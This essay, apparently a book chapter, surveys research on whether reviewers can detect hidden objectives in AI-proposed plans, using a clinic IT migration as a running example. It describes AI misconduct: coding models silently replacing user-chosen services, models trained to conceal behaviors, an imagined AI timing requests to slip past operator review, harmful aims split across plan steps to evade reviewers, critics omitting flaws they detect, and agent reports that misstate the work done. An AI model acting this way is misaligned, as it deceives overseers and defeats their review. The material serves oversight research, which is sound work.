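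Coding assistants are a useful real example because they often have to pick an outside service that the user hasn't named. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of programs, such as speech recognition and email. They used the Gini index to measure how unequally each model divided its picks among providers. The index is 0 when every provider gets an equal share and close to 1 when one gets nearly everything.

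The median index was 0.80, while the clinic's partial proposer would score 0.5. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a long list of providers that appear only occasionally raises the index. The shares for single tasks are easier to interpret. For example, one model, DeepSeek-V2.5, used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs.

Popularity explains only some of this. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%, but the seven models used Amazon in over 30% of their cloud hosting programs and Azure in 2%. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found a more ordinary influence on coding agents, whose choices of libraries closely followed the norms of each programming language. Public code and tutorials may show some providers far more often than their market shares suggest, so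 the low use of Azure isn't clear evidence of a preference against Microsoft.

The models sometimes also replaced a service that the user had already chosen. Zhang and colleagues began the study after one of them asked Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool, and the model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service. The models made such replacements in 2.0% of 571,057 responses to requests to change existing code. In a test, 87% of participants didn't notice the replacement and would have accepted the code.

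Many of these replacements may be side effects of rewriting. They were most common when models translated or debugged code, which often involves restructuring it, and the rate fell to 0.3% when models only added tests or features. The new services came from many different providers, and the mix differed from the one in programs the models wrote from scratch. If a firm preference caused most of the replacements, the two mixes would probably match more closely.

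Asking for fairness didn't help. On a smaller set of prompts, about half of them chosen because they had produced replacements before, the average replacement rate was about 30%. It rose to about 44% when the prompt asked for a fair and objective answer, and fell to about 10% when the prompt told the model to use the original service. Specifying the service worked much better than asking for fairness, but while it is easy to specify one service, it is tedious to specify 60.

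More recent evidence comes from *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) by Amplifying, a company that sells research on AI systems' product choices to the makers of those products. The study is close to a swap test because it gave two agents the same projects and questions without naming any tool. The table shows some of the largest gaps between the two agents' choices.

| Product | What it does | Codex | Claude Code |
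|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig, which OpenAI bought | Turns parts of a program on and off for testing | 27% | 0% |
| Bun, which Anthropic bought | Runs JavaScript programs | 13% | 63% |
| Cloudflare Workers | Runs programs close to their users | 49% | 9% |
| Twilio | Sends text messages | 25% | 59% |

The first two rows suggest that each agent favors its developer's products, but the gaps are also large for Cloudflare and Twilio, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic bought. The agents' most frequent choice was the same in 7 of 12 categories, and it was usually to write the feature themselves. Amplifying calls the gaps correlational and mentions documentation and training data as possible causes. The two agents also differ in many ways besides their objectives.

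The dates also make it less likely that the Claude model in the comparison favored Bun because Anthropic owns it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, but the model's training data ended in August 2025. The model may have favored Bun for the same technical reasons that attracted Anthropic. A cleaner test would be to tell the same agent in some runs that Anthropic owns Bun and in others that a rival does, and leave everything else unchanged.

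Preferences can change with a new version of the same product. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* put the same questions to five Claude models. The share of answers in which the model wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool was 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 21.4% for Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, whose training data ends at the same time, agreed 95% of the time on whether to write code or use an existing tool, but only 80% of the time on the exact tool.

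Some of the reasons were ordinary. In one project, Fable wrote its own login system because the outside service needed an account that only a person could create. A clinic that had learned one model's habits over nine plans would have to check them again after the model was updated.

### Preferences in strings of numbers

A person can recognize a company's name, but preferences may also be present in details that mean nothing to a human reader. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes developed a preference for cats too.

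This effect, *subliminal learning*, suggests that a person could read every detail and miss a preference that another model could pick up. In the notation above, the numbers carry information about *G* that only certain readers can extract. If the clinic trained one AI on another's old plans, inspecting those plans might not show which habits the new system would learn.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model, and it was strongest for add-ons of medium size. It disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on using the same introductory instructions in training and testing. In one setup, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the instructions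 used in training, but in only 12.9% with no instructions.

Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so Nief and colleagues studied only models whose internals are public. Their results make subliminal learning a weaker explanation for preferences in ordinary plans, though they don't rule it out for every way of training a model.

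### Searching for a trained-in objective

An auditor who suspects a hidden aim can question the system, choose situations likely to reveal the aim, and repeat them, rather than wait for plans to arrive. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models for *AuditBench* to see how well this works. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, promoting itself or opposing AI regulation, and used additional training to teach it not to admit to the behavior.

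The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Audits using only ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having another model write many varied beginnings of texts for the test model to continue. Another tool, from an earlier auditing study by Marks and colleagues (2025), had the test model write the user's next message instead of its own.

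Success depended greatly on how often the behavior appeared. Using conversation alone, the auditor found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the test models had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but it helped much less when they had learned from examples of the behavior itself, especially if they had received the stronger training against confession. Tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best conversational ones.

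In some ways, these audits were easier than the clinic's problem. The auditor knew there was something to find, could ask whatever it liked and had ten guesses, while the manager has one plan and no particular reason for suspicion. But most proposers have not been trained to deny their preferences, and a stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do much better. A system that can tell when someone is testing it is harder to audit. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no finite set of behavioral tests can uniquely identify such a system's underlying aims.

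### What behavior can't settle

Even complete knowledge of what a system does would not settle what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for attempts to learn people's values from their behavior, but the argument also covers an AI proposer. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions. An observer who knows the agent's full behavior π looks for a pair such that

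*p*(*R*) = π

Any reward function can produce exactly the observed behavior when paired with some planner. A proposer that always picks provider X could prefer X and plan well, prefer to avoid X and reliably act against that preference, or have no preference and pick X mechanically.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy of preferring the simplest explanation fails here. A planner that outputs π whatever the reward is about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation gives another that is about as simple but has the opposite goal. To choose among these explanations, an observer needs assumptions about how rational the agent is, which observation alone can't supply.

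Besides observing the AI's plans, the clinic can give the AI a different objective and see how the plan changes, and the developer can examine how it trained the model. These checks make some of the strange explanations very unlikely. But the swap test assumes that the AI pursues the objective in its instructions. An aim it acquired in training would stay the same when the clinic changed that objective, so the details serving that aim might not change and the test could miss them. Using a different company's system could expose such an aim.

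Another approach is to measure how strongly behavior points toward a goal without asking what the system really wants. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among *n* options, their measure is

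the highest average of [log π_β(*d*) − log(1/*n*)] over all values of β

Here π_β(*d*) is the probability that an agent with skill β would choose option *d*. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and increasingly favors options that serve the goal as β rises. A mouse that turns toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. The clinic's partial proposer scores 0.79 bits per choice out of a possible 2. This matches the figure from the nine-choice calculation because both compare the proposer's picks with an even split, so this measure has the same difficulty when one provider is simply better.

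The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the manager looks only at price and punctuality, a proposer that strongly favors provider X may seem to have no goal beyond those two. Yet any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking those actions. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may only mean that someone measured the wrong thing. They also prove that if a system can influence one outcome only through another, it will score at least as high for the intermediate outcome. So if access to the clinic's records were the AI's only route to a maintenance contract, it would score at least as high for seeking the access as for seeking the contract.

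*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes this measure on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. That may be right philosophically, but the clinic only needs to know whether this proposer's details would differ from those of a proposer it had reason to trust. It can compare the two proposers' plans without deciding what a goal is.

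The clinic can also arrange the work so that different objectives lead to different actions early on. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) call this *Goal Recognition Design*. They measure a setting by its *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an agent can take along a best route to its goal before an observer can tell which goal it is pursuing. In the clinic's plan, an AI pursuing a safe move and one pursuing a maintenance contract might take the same steps until Sunday night, when only the first closes the account. If the clinic requires a separate request for any access after Sunday, the AI pursuing the contract has to submit one, and the manager sees the difference before anyone approves the plan.

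Such rules work less well when agents have room to waste steps. In an example from Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), travelers walk through an airport toward different gates. If everyone takes a shortest route, one barrier reduces the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 steps to 0. If travelers may take up to two extra steps, the worst case is 6, the same barrier doesn't reduce it, and three barriers are needed to bring it to 0. Planners leave slack for good reasons, but every spare day of access or extra copy of the records that the clinic allows makes it harder to tell early what the proposer is trying to do.

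## Whether breaking a plan into parts reveals its goals

The clinic manager could split the 400 steps into 40 groups of ten and give each group to a different colleague, who would judge it and write a line about it. Someone else would read those lines in batches, judge each batch and pass the result up, until there was one verdict on the whole plan. Any of these readers could use an AI assistant.

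Splitting a plan among reviewers works best for steps that look bad on their own. At the refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment, a manager who tires as she reads the whole plan has about a 13% chance of catching at least one of two bad steps. If 40 colleagues read ten steps each, nobody gets tired, so the refusal rate stays at its early level of 17% and the chance rises to 31%. If two colleagues read each group of steps and make their mistakes independently, it rises to about 53%.

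More readers also raise more false alarms, so how their judgements are combined matters as much as how the work is split. If each of the 40 readers independently rejects a sound group 5% of the time, and one rejection stops the plan, they will stop a good plan 87% of the time.

### Where the procedure comes from

Researchers developed this procedure mainly to train AI on work that people can't judge directly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes explained one version, iterated amplification. A person trains a model to imitate how they do small tasks, then solves a bigger problem by passing parts of it to that model. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. After enough rounds, one model does the work of a large tree of helpers.

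*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modeling*, which applies decomposition to evaluation. The proposal was a research direction, not an experimental result. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the first agent learns from human feedback alone, and each later level relies on feedback from the level below. The survey notes that the feedback might not be good enough to train an accurate reward model, and that people might fail to notice deceptive behavior in the reward model or the agent.

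*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) put the idea into practice. The system summarized short passages of a book, then summarized those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Training began with the lowest level, and the models trained at that level helped people judge the levels above. Wu and colleagues showed that the approach could work on a difficult, large-scale task. Someone judging the top summary can save a great deal of reading by comparing it with the summaries below instead of with the book. But if a lower summary leaves out an important event, that comparison won't reveal the omission.

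### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought (2020), a research organization, tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only a small part of it. Ought calls the general idea *factored cognition*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotes. Another expert added quotes as counterevidence. Each judge saw a single step, such as one smaller claim with its quotes, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

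| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The main claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims as well | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The procedure accepted few false claims but rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the judgements, which makes the results in the table look better than those from a fresh test would. With more ordinary settings, accuracy in the last row falls to 59%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

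Under those ordinary settings, the procedure accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases the judges overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread abroad despite a ban. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but the reviewer was actually glad about its artistic treatment of history. Similarly, a colleague at the clinic might approve ten sensible clean-up steps without noticing that none of them archives the logs.

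Some true claims failed because their evidence was spread across several sentences. One review described how a film's heroine put up with a racist, a rude driver and a stranger who spoiled her book. No single sentence revealed much about the quality of the film, but the paragraph as a whole was clearly positive. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, but didn't test any.

### What falls between the groups

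A plan's purpose can be spread across its steps in the same way. Suppose step 131 sends the second copy of the records to the outside provider, step 262 gives the administrator account the password for that copy, and step 388 leaves the account open after Sunday. Each step has a good explanation, including step 262, since someone needs the password to restore the copy. Together, the steps let whoever controls the account read every patient's records from outside the clinic.

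These steps are in groups 14, 27 and 39, so no colleague sees more than one of them. Each group of ten steps contains 45 pairs, so the 40 groups contain 1,800 pairs. The whole plan has 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs, so only about 2.3% of pairs are seen together by a colleague. If the manager assigned steps to groups at random, the chance that these three would land in the same group is about 1 in 2,200.

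Larger groups don't help much, because each would need about 200 steps to cover half the pairs. Covering every pair with overlapping groups of ten would take at least 1,774 reviews. The people higher up see all 40 groups, but only as one-line summaries. "Gives the administrator the passwords needed to restore the backup" is a fair summary of group 27, but it doesn't hint at a problem with group 39.

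The manager does better if she groups the steps by topic. About 40 of them deal with accounts, logs and outside companies. A security specialist who reads all 40 sees all 780 pairs among them, including the three that matter here. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) develops a related idea for tasks that are hard to split, dividing the supervision by reviewers' expertise. Dividing supervision this way can still miss a purpose that crosses specialties. A preference for one storage provider is also hard to find, because it shows only in a pattern across about nine choices, which may all look fine to a security specialist.

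### When no fragment contains the aim

A stronger claim is that the aim may not appear in any part of the AI's reasoning. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares imagines an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory and has been trained to drop any thought about deceiving its operators. The AI notices that long instructions lead to delays, which happen because the operators are reading them. It treats the delays as a technical problem, translates the problem into an abstract network, and finds that it should send the long request on a certain weekday, after a dozen short ones. This gets the request around review, although the AI never thought about avoiding review.

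Soares calls the story fanciful and says real AI reasoning would look different. He argues that useful general skills, such as looking at a problem from another angle, can combine in ways that no rule against deceptive thoughts covers. One reply is that an AI with a strong desire to be open would use those same skills to find and remove anything misleading in its plans. Another is that a good enough check would recognize an attempt to avoid review however the AI described it. Soares thinks achieving this would take much more understanding of an AI's reasoning than people expect.

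The alignment researcher Mark Xu commented that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly want it to report its reasoning faithfully, which is different from penalizing deceptive thoughts. Soares answered that it is hard to make an AI care about reporting faithfully. A story can't show how likely any of this is. Someone reviewing the finished plan has an advantage over a filter on thoughts, because she can ask what the steps do together. For example, sending a dozen short requests before a long one makes the operators less likely to read the long one, whatever the AI was thinking.

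### Reliable steps and combined judgements

Splitting now works very well for carrying out some long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that completed a million-step task by splitting it up, checking for errors locally and taking votes. At the clinic, an AI that gets each of the 400 steps right 99.9% of the time has only a 67% chance of getting them all right. Taking a majority vote of three attempts at each step raises that chance to about 99.9%, if the attempts make independent errors.

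Voting removes errors that the voters don't share, but three copies of a model that prefers provider X will all vote for X. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that using AI to check AI can make work look better checked than it is when the checker and the worker fail in the same ways. A checker from another model family can help. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), same-sized models from different families found errors on a multiple-choice knowledge test as well as a much stronger checker did, but stronger checkers did better on open-ended factual questions.

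*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises two doubts about using this kind of splitting to oversee difficult research. The small tasks still need judgement, and existing methods can't properly combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. To see the second problem at the clinic, suppose each of the 40 readers is 99% sure that their group is safe. If the risks are independent, the whole plan has a 67% chance of being safe. If all the risks come from one shared cause, the chance could be as high as 99%. If at most one group can be unsafe, it is only 60%. The manager can't tell from the 40 judgements alone which figure is right.

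Some problems also arise only after people have reviewed the parts of a plan. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents for long tasks, reports that plans written before execution routinely break constraints that emerge only once the work starts. The AI then has to change the plan, and people who approved the original parts may not see the new steps.

### Debate as a way to choose what to check

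Checking every piece takes a lot of work, so in 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems defend opposite answers before a human judge and argue about which piece matters. At the clinic, the proposer would defend the plan while a critic attacked it. Suppose the plan has four sections, each with ten groups of ten steps. The critic picks a section, then a group, then a step, so the judge reads at most 4 + 10 + 10 = 24 short items. If the critic picks well, the judge can reject a bad plan after seeing very little of it.

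A critic could also object to a combination of steps, which would help catch purposes that people miss when they read the groups separately. Barnes and Christiano describe a version of this problem in *Debate update* (2020), from debates they ran with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, and the opponent had to pick a single claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported overall, so that the opponent could attack the overall impression. They also let debaters question a saved copy of their opponent that didn't know what came later in the debate, which makes it harder for a debater to change the meaning of an earlier statement.

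These fixes help if the critic can find the flaw. The original theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find it, but real systems don't. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation can be short for an AI but far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge. Debate is meant to follow one path through the long version, but a dishonest debater can exploit the parts that neither side can search.

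### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found that their dishonest debaters could often produce an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Such a debate goes like this:

1. The dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false answer. Only a few of its steps are wrong, and the debater doesn't know which.
2. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the answer is false but can't find the error, and can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
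3. The judge checks a step, which is almost always correct.
4. When a long argument is sound, a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about it, and the judge again finds a correct step.

The judge therefore sees nearly the same thing in both cases. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, an enormous number whose prime factors nobody has found. A quick test proves that the factors exist. A dishonest debater can still pick a number X, claim that there is no factor below X and none above it, and conclude that there are none. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to know something about the factors to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard, but they could construct less obvious arguments of the same kind for all the physics questions they had been studying.

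It doesn't take much skill to build a misleading argument like this. The debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After enough rounds, the argument rests on several false claims that sound like things an honest person would say.

Random checks are a poor defense against hidden errors. Suppose a judge thinks a 400-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one hidden error. She checks 40 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. Since she would miss the error 90% of the time, her confidence that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 53%.

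A single bad step in the clinic's plan wouldn't be hidden in this sense, because an AI critic can read all 400 steps in moments. Combinations are harder to check, since there are about 10.6 million sets of three steps and more than a billion sets of four, in addition to the 79,800 pairs. But if the proposer intended the open access, it can identify the steps that matter, whereas in an obfuscated argument not even the dishonest debater can locate the flaw. A critic built from the same model as the proposer might work out such a plan much faster than an outsider could, if its training rewards it for reporting what it finds.

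### Betting on the estimates

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the error. A *prover* argues for an answer, and an *estimator* only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then show that an estimate is wrong.

Suppose the clinic's AI is the prover and claims that nobody outside the clinic can open the records on Monday. The estimator gives a probability that this is true. The prover either bets that this probability is too low or too high or declines to bet, and in either case splits the claim into smaller ones. The estimator then gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other. The prover picks one of them, and the next round starts with a bet on its probability. After the last split, a person judges the remaining claim.

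In each round, the prover receives

stake × bet × (new answer − earlier probability)

and the estimator loses the same amount. The bet is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for no bet. The new answer is 1 for true and 0 for false. Until the last round, it comes from a random draw based on the estimator's own new probabilities, so the prover can profit if the estimator contradicts itself and the prover has predicted the direction of the change. In the last round, it comes from the person. The stakes grow from round to round, so an honest prover that catches a false estimate late can recover its earlier losses.

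Suppose the prover offers ten final claims, of which one is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each of the ten a probability of 90%. These probabilities are consistent because exactly one of the ten is false. The prover picks a claim at random and bets that 90% is too low. With a stake of 1, it wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Its average gain is therefore zero, and the estimator has stopped the false argument without finding the error.

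Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable way to split its claim into smaller problems can win against any estimator. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator of comparable computing power can beat it on average, even if neither can solve the smaller problems. A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem, which had defined the key assumption wrongly.

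That assumption is called *stability*. A split has stability ρ if an error of at most ε in the probability of each smaller claim changes the overall answer with probability at most ρ × ε. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If the clinic's claim depends on ten smaller claims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because errors of 1% in each can add up to 10%.

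This is a serious limitation for the clinic, since "no step leaves outside access" depends on every step. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives a similar example, in which finding that a company has broken no law depends on hundreds of pages of records. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels of splitting. When ρ equals the number of pieces, the protocol saves little over choosing pieces at random. If the honest prover has only unstable ways to split a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim.

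The clinic can sometimes make its claim more stable with independent evidence. Suppose either a full inventory of accounts and copies on Monday or a separate security test would be enough to establish the claim. The claim is in doubt only if both are wrong, so an error of 1% in each changes the answer by at most 1%. This is a good reason to ask for evidence about the result as well as arguments about the steps.

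Besides stability, the guarantee for honest provers requires that the prover can answer all the smaller claims correctly and that the person judges the last one correctly. The estimator must also exist in practice, but the proof constructs it using correct answers that nobody would have during training. The proven limit on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of pieces in each split. This factor is 64 for two pieces but about a billion for ten. The result concerns average rewards over many questions, not the verdict in each debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left experiments with language models for later.

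*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single prover instead of two systems, but needs a different assumption about how robust the calculation is to errors. It too leaves experiments for later. Its checker must also have a description of the calculation to be done. The clinic manager knows what she wants on Monday, but she has no independent description of how to achieve it.

### What happens when people judge debates

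Experiments with human judges are moderately encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges answered before the debate, so the researchers could measure what it added. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain that would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.028). On related topics, it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the *p*-value was 1.0, so this gain is no evidence that the benefit transfers, although the paper says it does. Results for weaker AI judges ranged from clear improvement to decline.

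*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive results for debate come from experiments in which the judge can't see the reference material. Debate can then help simply because the debaters quote that material. A judge who can read it herself may gain less, and a persuasive liar can still win. The clinic manager is somewhere in between because she has all 400 steps but no time to read them, so quotes from the plan could help her more than this criticism suggests.

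Debate also gets less reliable as the AI gets stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best of the four when compared at the same gap in ability between overseer and AI, but success rates in all four fell as the AI got stronger.

These experiments used film reviews, physics problems, questions with known answers, and games. None asked people to find an aim spread across a long plan. A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers could write two versions of a 400-step plan, one with a harmful combination of steps, and give several teams the same total reading time. One team would read the plan in order, one would split it into groups, one would sort it by topic, and one would have an AI critic. False alarms would matter as much as harmful plans caught,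 because Ought's procedure kept out false claims partly by rejecting many true ones.

### Critiques, and flaws the critic leaves out

A single AI critic is simpler than a debate. It lists the faults in a piece of work, and the reviewer decides whether each one is real. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues proposed an early method in which models criticize their own answers. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends this to critiques of critiques. Its experiments with people and AI systems support the idea that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that this can hold for further rounds.

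At the clinic, one AI might object that step 388 leaves an account open. A second might answer that someone needs the account for repairs, and a third that repairs need only a limited account that expires on Monday night. The manager can judge this exchange without knowing much about computer systems. But if the AIs see only group 39, further rounds of debate won't reveal that the account can also be used to open the outside copy. An AI can read all 400 steps at once, so there is little reason to restrict it to the groups that suit human readers.

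Help from AI doesn't always improve a reviewer's judgement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that people working with AI have outperformed both people alone and AI alone on some question-answering tasks, but that the benefits depend heavily on the task.

A critic may also notice a flaw and not mention it. Barnes and Christiano argue that if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also tell people what those consequences are. It is hard to train a model to do this when nobody knows the right answer, because supervisors are likely to reward whatever sounds plausible to them. A critic trained this way might leave out a subtle problem that the manager would dismiss and report a minor one that she would accept at once.

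The clinic could test for this by planting flaws in plans. It would show the AI a flawed and a clean version of each plan and ask which is better. In separate conversations, it would show the AI only the flawed version and ask what is wrong. Suppose the AI picks the clean version 90% of the time but names the flaw only 60% of the time. Because blind guesses would be right half the time, the 90% score suggests that the AI detects the flaw in about 80% of cases and guesses in the rest. If so, it fails to mention about a quarter of the flaws it can detect. The comparison is imperfect because seeing both versions makes the flaw easier to find. Asking the AI about specific risks may be enough to fix the problem.

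### Choosing at random where nobody can check

Pfau and Irving (2025) assume in *Unexploitable search* that some misuse of open choices will escape every check. In a comment, one of them describes a case where reviewers would recognize any single catastrophic step but not a harmful setup spread over several steps. A useful defense would make it hard for the AI to coordinate its choices.

In one proposed game, a system called Bob secretly picks a description of bad answers, and another, Alice, writes an answer. Alice wins if her answer doesn't fit the description. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and doesn't fit. Alice does best by spreading her answers widely over the good solutions, which makes it hard to pursue a hidden aim consistently.

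A commenter objected that Bob could also use descriptions of harmless answers, which would push Alice toward harmful ones. The commenter thought it might work better to keep the AI close to what a careful person would do. The reply was that harmful aims are hard to combine without the harm becoming visible, so the two kinds of description wouldn't have the same effect. An experiment is still needed to show that the game works with real models.

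The clinic can use a much simpler version. If four storage providers are equally good, the manager can choose among them at random each time. The choice then carries no information about the proposer's objective, even if nobody learns what that objective was. But someone other than the proposer has to write the list, or it may contain only options that serve the proposer's aim. Every option on the list also has to be acceptable. If deleting the logs is one of four ways to clean up the old system, a fair draw will choose deletion one time in four.

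## Whether summaries and reports reveal what the details contain

The clinic manager could also leave the plan whole and ask for a better summary, but she would then depend on whatever writes it. A commenter on Karnofsky's 2012 essay raised this problem for tool AI, arguing that it takes a great deal of intelligence to describe a general plan's consequences in human terms. The system that did this wouldn't be a safe tool by Karnofsky's standard, because it wouldn't offer alternative summaries or explain how it had made the one it gave. If the manager asked for a summary of the summarizer's work, she would depend on another summarizer in the same way.

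Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) argues that the most effective plan for a hard goal will probably be a long series of commands, emails and payments, so people have to judge it by its summary. Armstrong concludes that the ability to summarize is "nearly the entirety of the problem". If the system aims for summaries that people will later agree were good, it may favor a plan that changes their minds so that they do. People also can't pick the best summarizer by comparing summaries, since they don't know what the plans contain. Armstrong thinks spot checks are the best they can do, and that these offer little security.

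He was writing about a superintelligence, but the clinic's plan is easier to check because a person can read any step of it. Before relying on a summarizer, the clinic could take 30 old plans, add one serious step to each, such as permanently deleting the logs, and count how many summaries mention it. A summarizer that omits such steps 10% of the time has a 96% chance of omitting at least one in the test. The regress can therefore stop when somebody compares a summary with a plan they know well. But the test only covers the kinds of steps somebody thought to add.

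### How much of the work a report mentions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) makes a similar comparison for the reports that coding agents write when they finish a job. It covers 5,851 sessions in which developers used such agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. The software around the agent logged every action, and the researchers split each final report into separate claims and matched them to the log.

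On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored the list with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a list includes wrong items or omits right ones. The average score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

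Both figures largely reflect how short the reports were compared with the logs. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match at most one action, even a claim like "I updated the twelve login pages", so four claims could cover no more than 7% of a 59-action log. A list of four correct items would get an F1 score of 0.13 against 59 actions.

Developers don't want a report with 59 items, especially when many of the actions only involved looking at files. Which actions the report leaves out matters more than how many it leaves out. About 0.3% of the logged actions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. The clinic would learn more about its logs from how often reports mention those actions than from an average over all actions.

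An incomplete report is also a poor predictor of whether developers will later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where they did, the share of actions missing from the report was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

In the 2,646 sessions with both a recognizable plan and a log, agents also abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had announced. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then examined whether the reports were closer to the plan or the log. Their index subtracts a report's fit with the log from its fit with the plan, so a positive index means that the report is closer to the plan. Suppose an agent plans to copy the records, check them and reconnect the laboratory, but skips the check. If the report lists all three steps, it fits the plan completely and the log by two thirds, which gives an index of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

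The median index was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the index rose as the agent's actions departed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55), and in the sessions with the largest departures, reports usually did resemble the plan more.

Some of this link may arise because both measures use the same log. A log without any checks, for example, will fit both the plan and the report worse. Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report hardly changed the result, but it doesn't remove this overlap. The researchers also sorted actions into only six types. They don't claim that the agents meant to mislead anyone. If the drift is real, it is a problem for a reviewer who approved the plan, because a report that repeats the plan looks like confirmation that the agent followed it.

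### Silence and false claims

An agent can leave a gap out of its report, or it can state that there is no gap. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a set of tests called OverclaimBench to distinguish the two. They gave 12 recent models up to five review jobs each, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job's files were short enough for every model to take in at once. The researchers prompted each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

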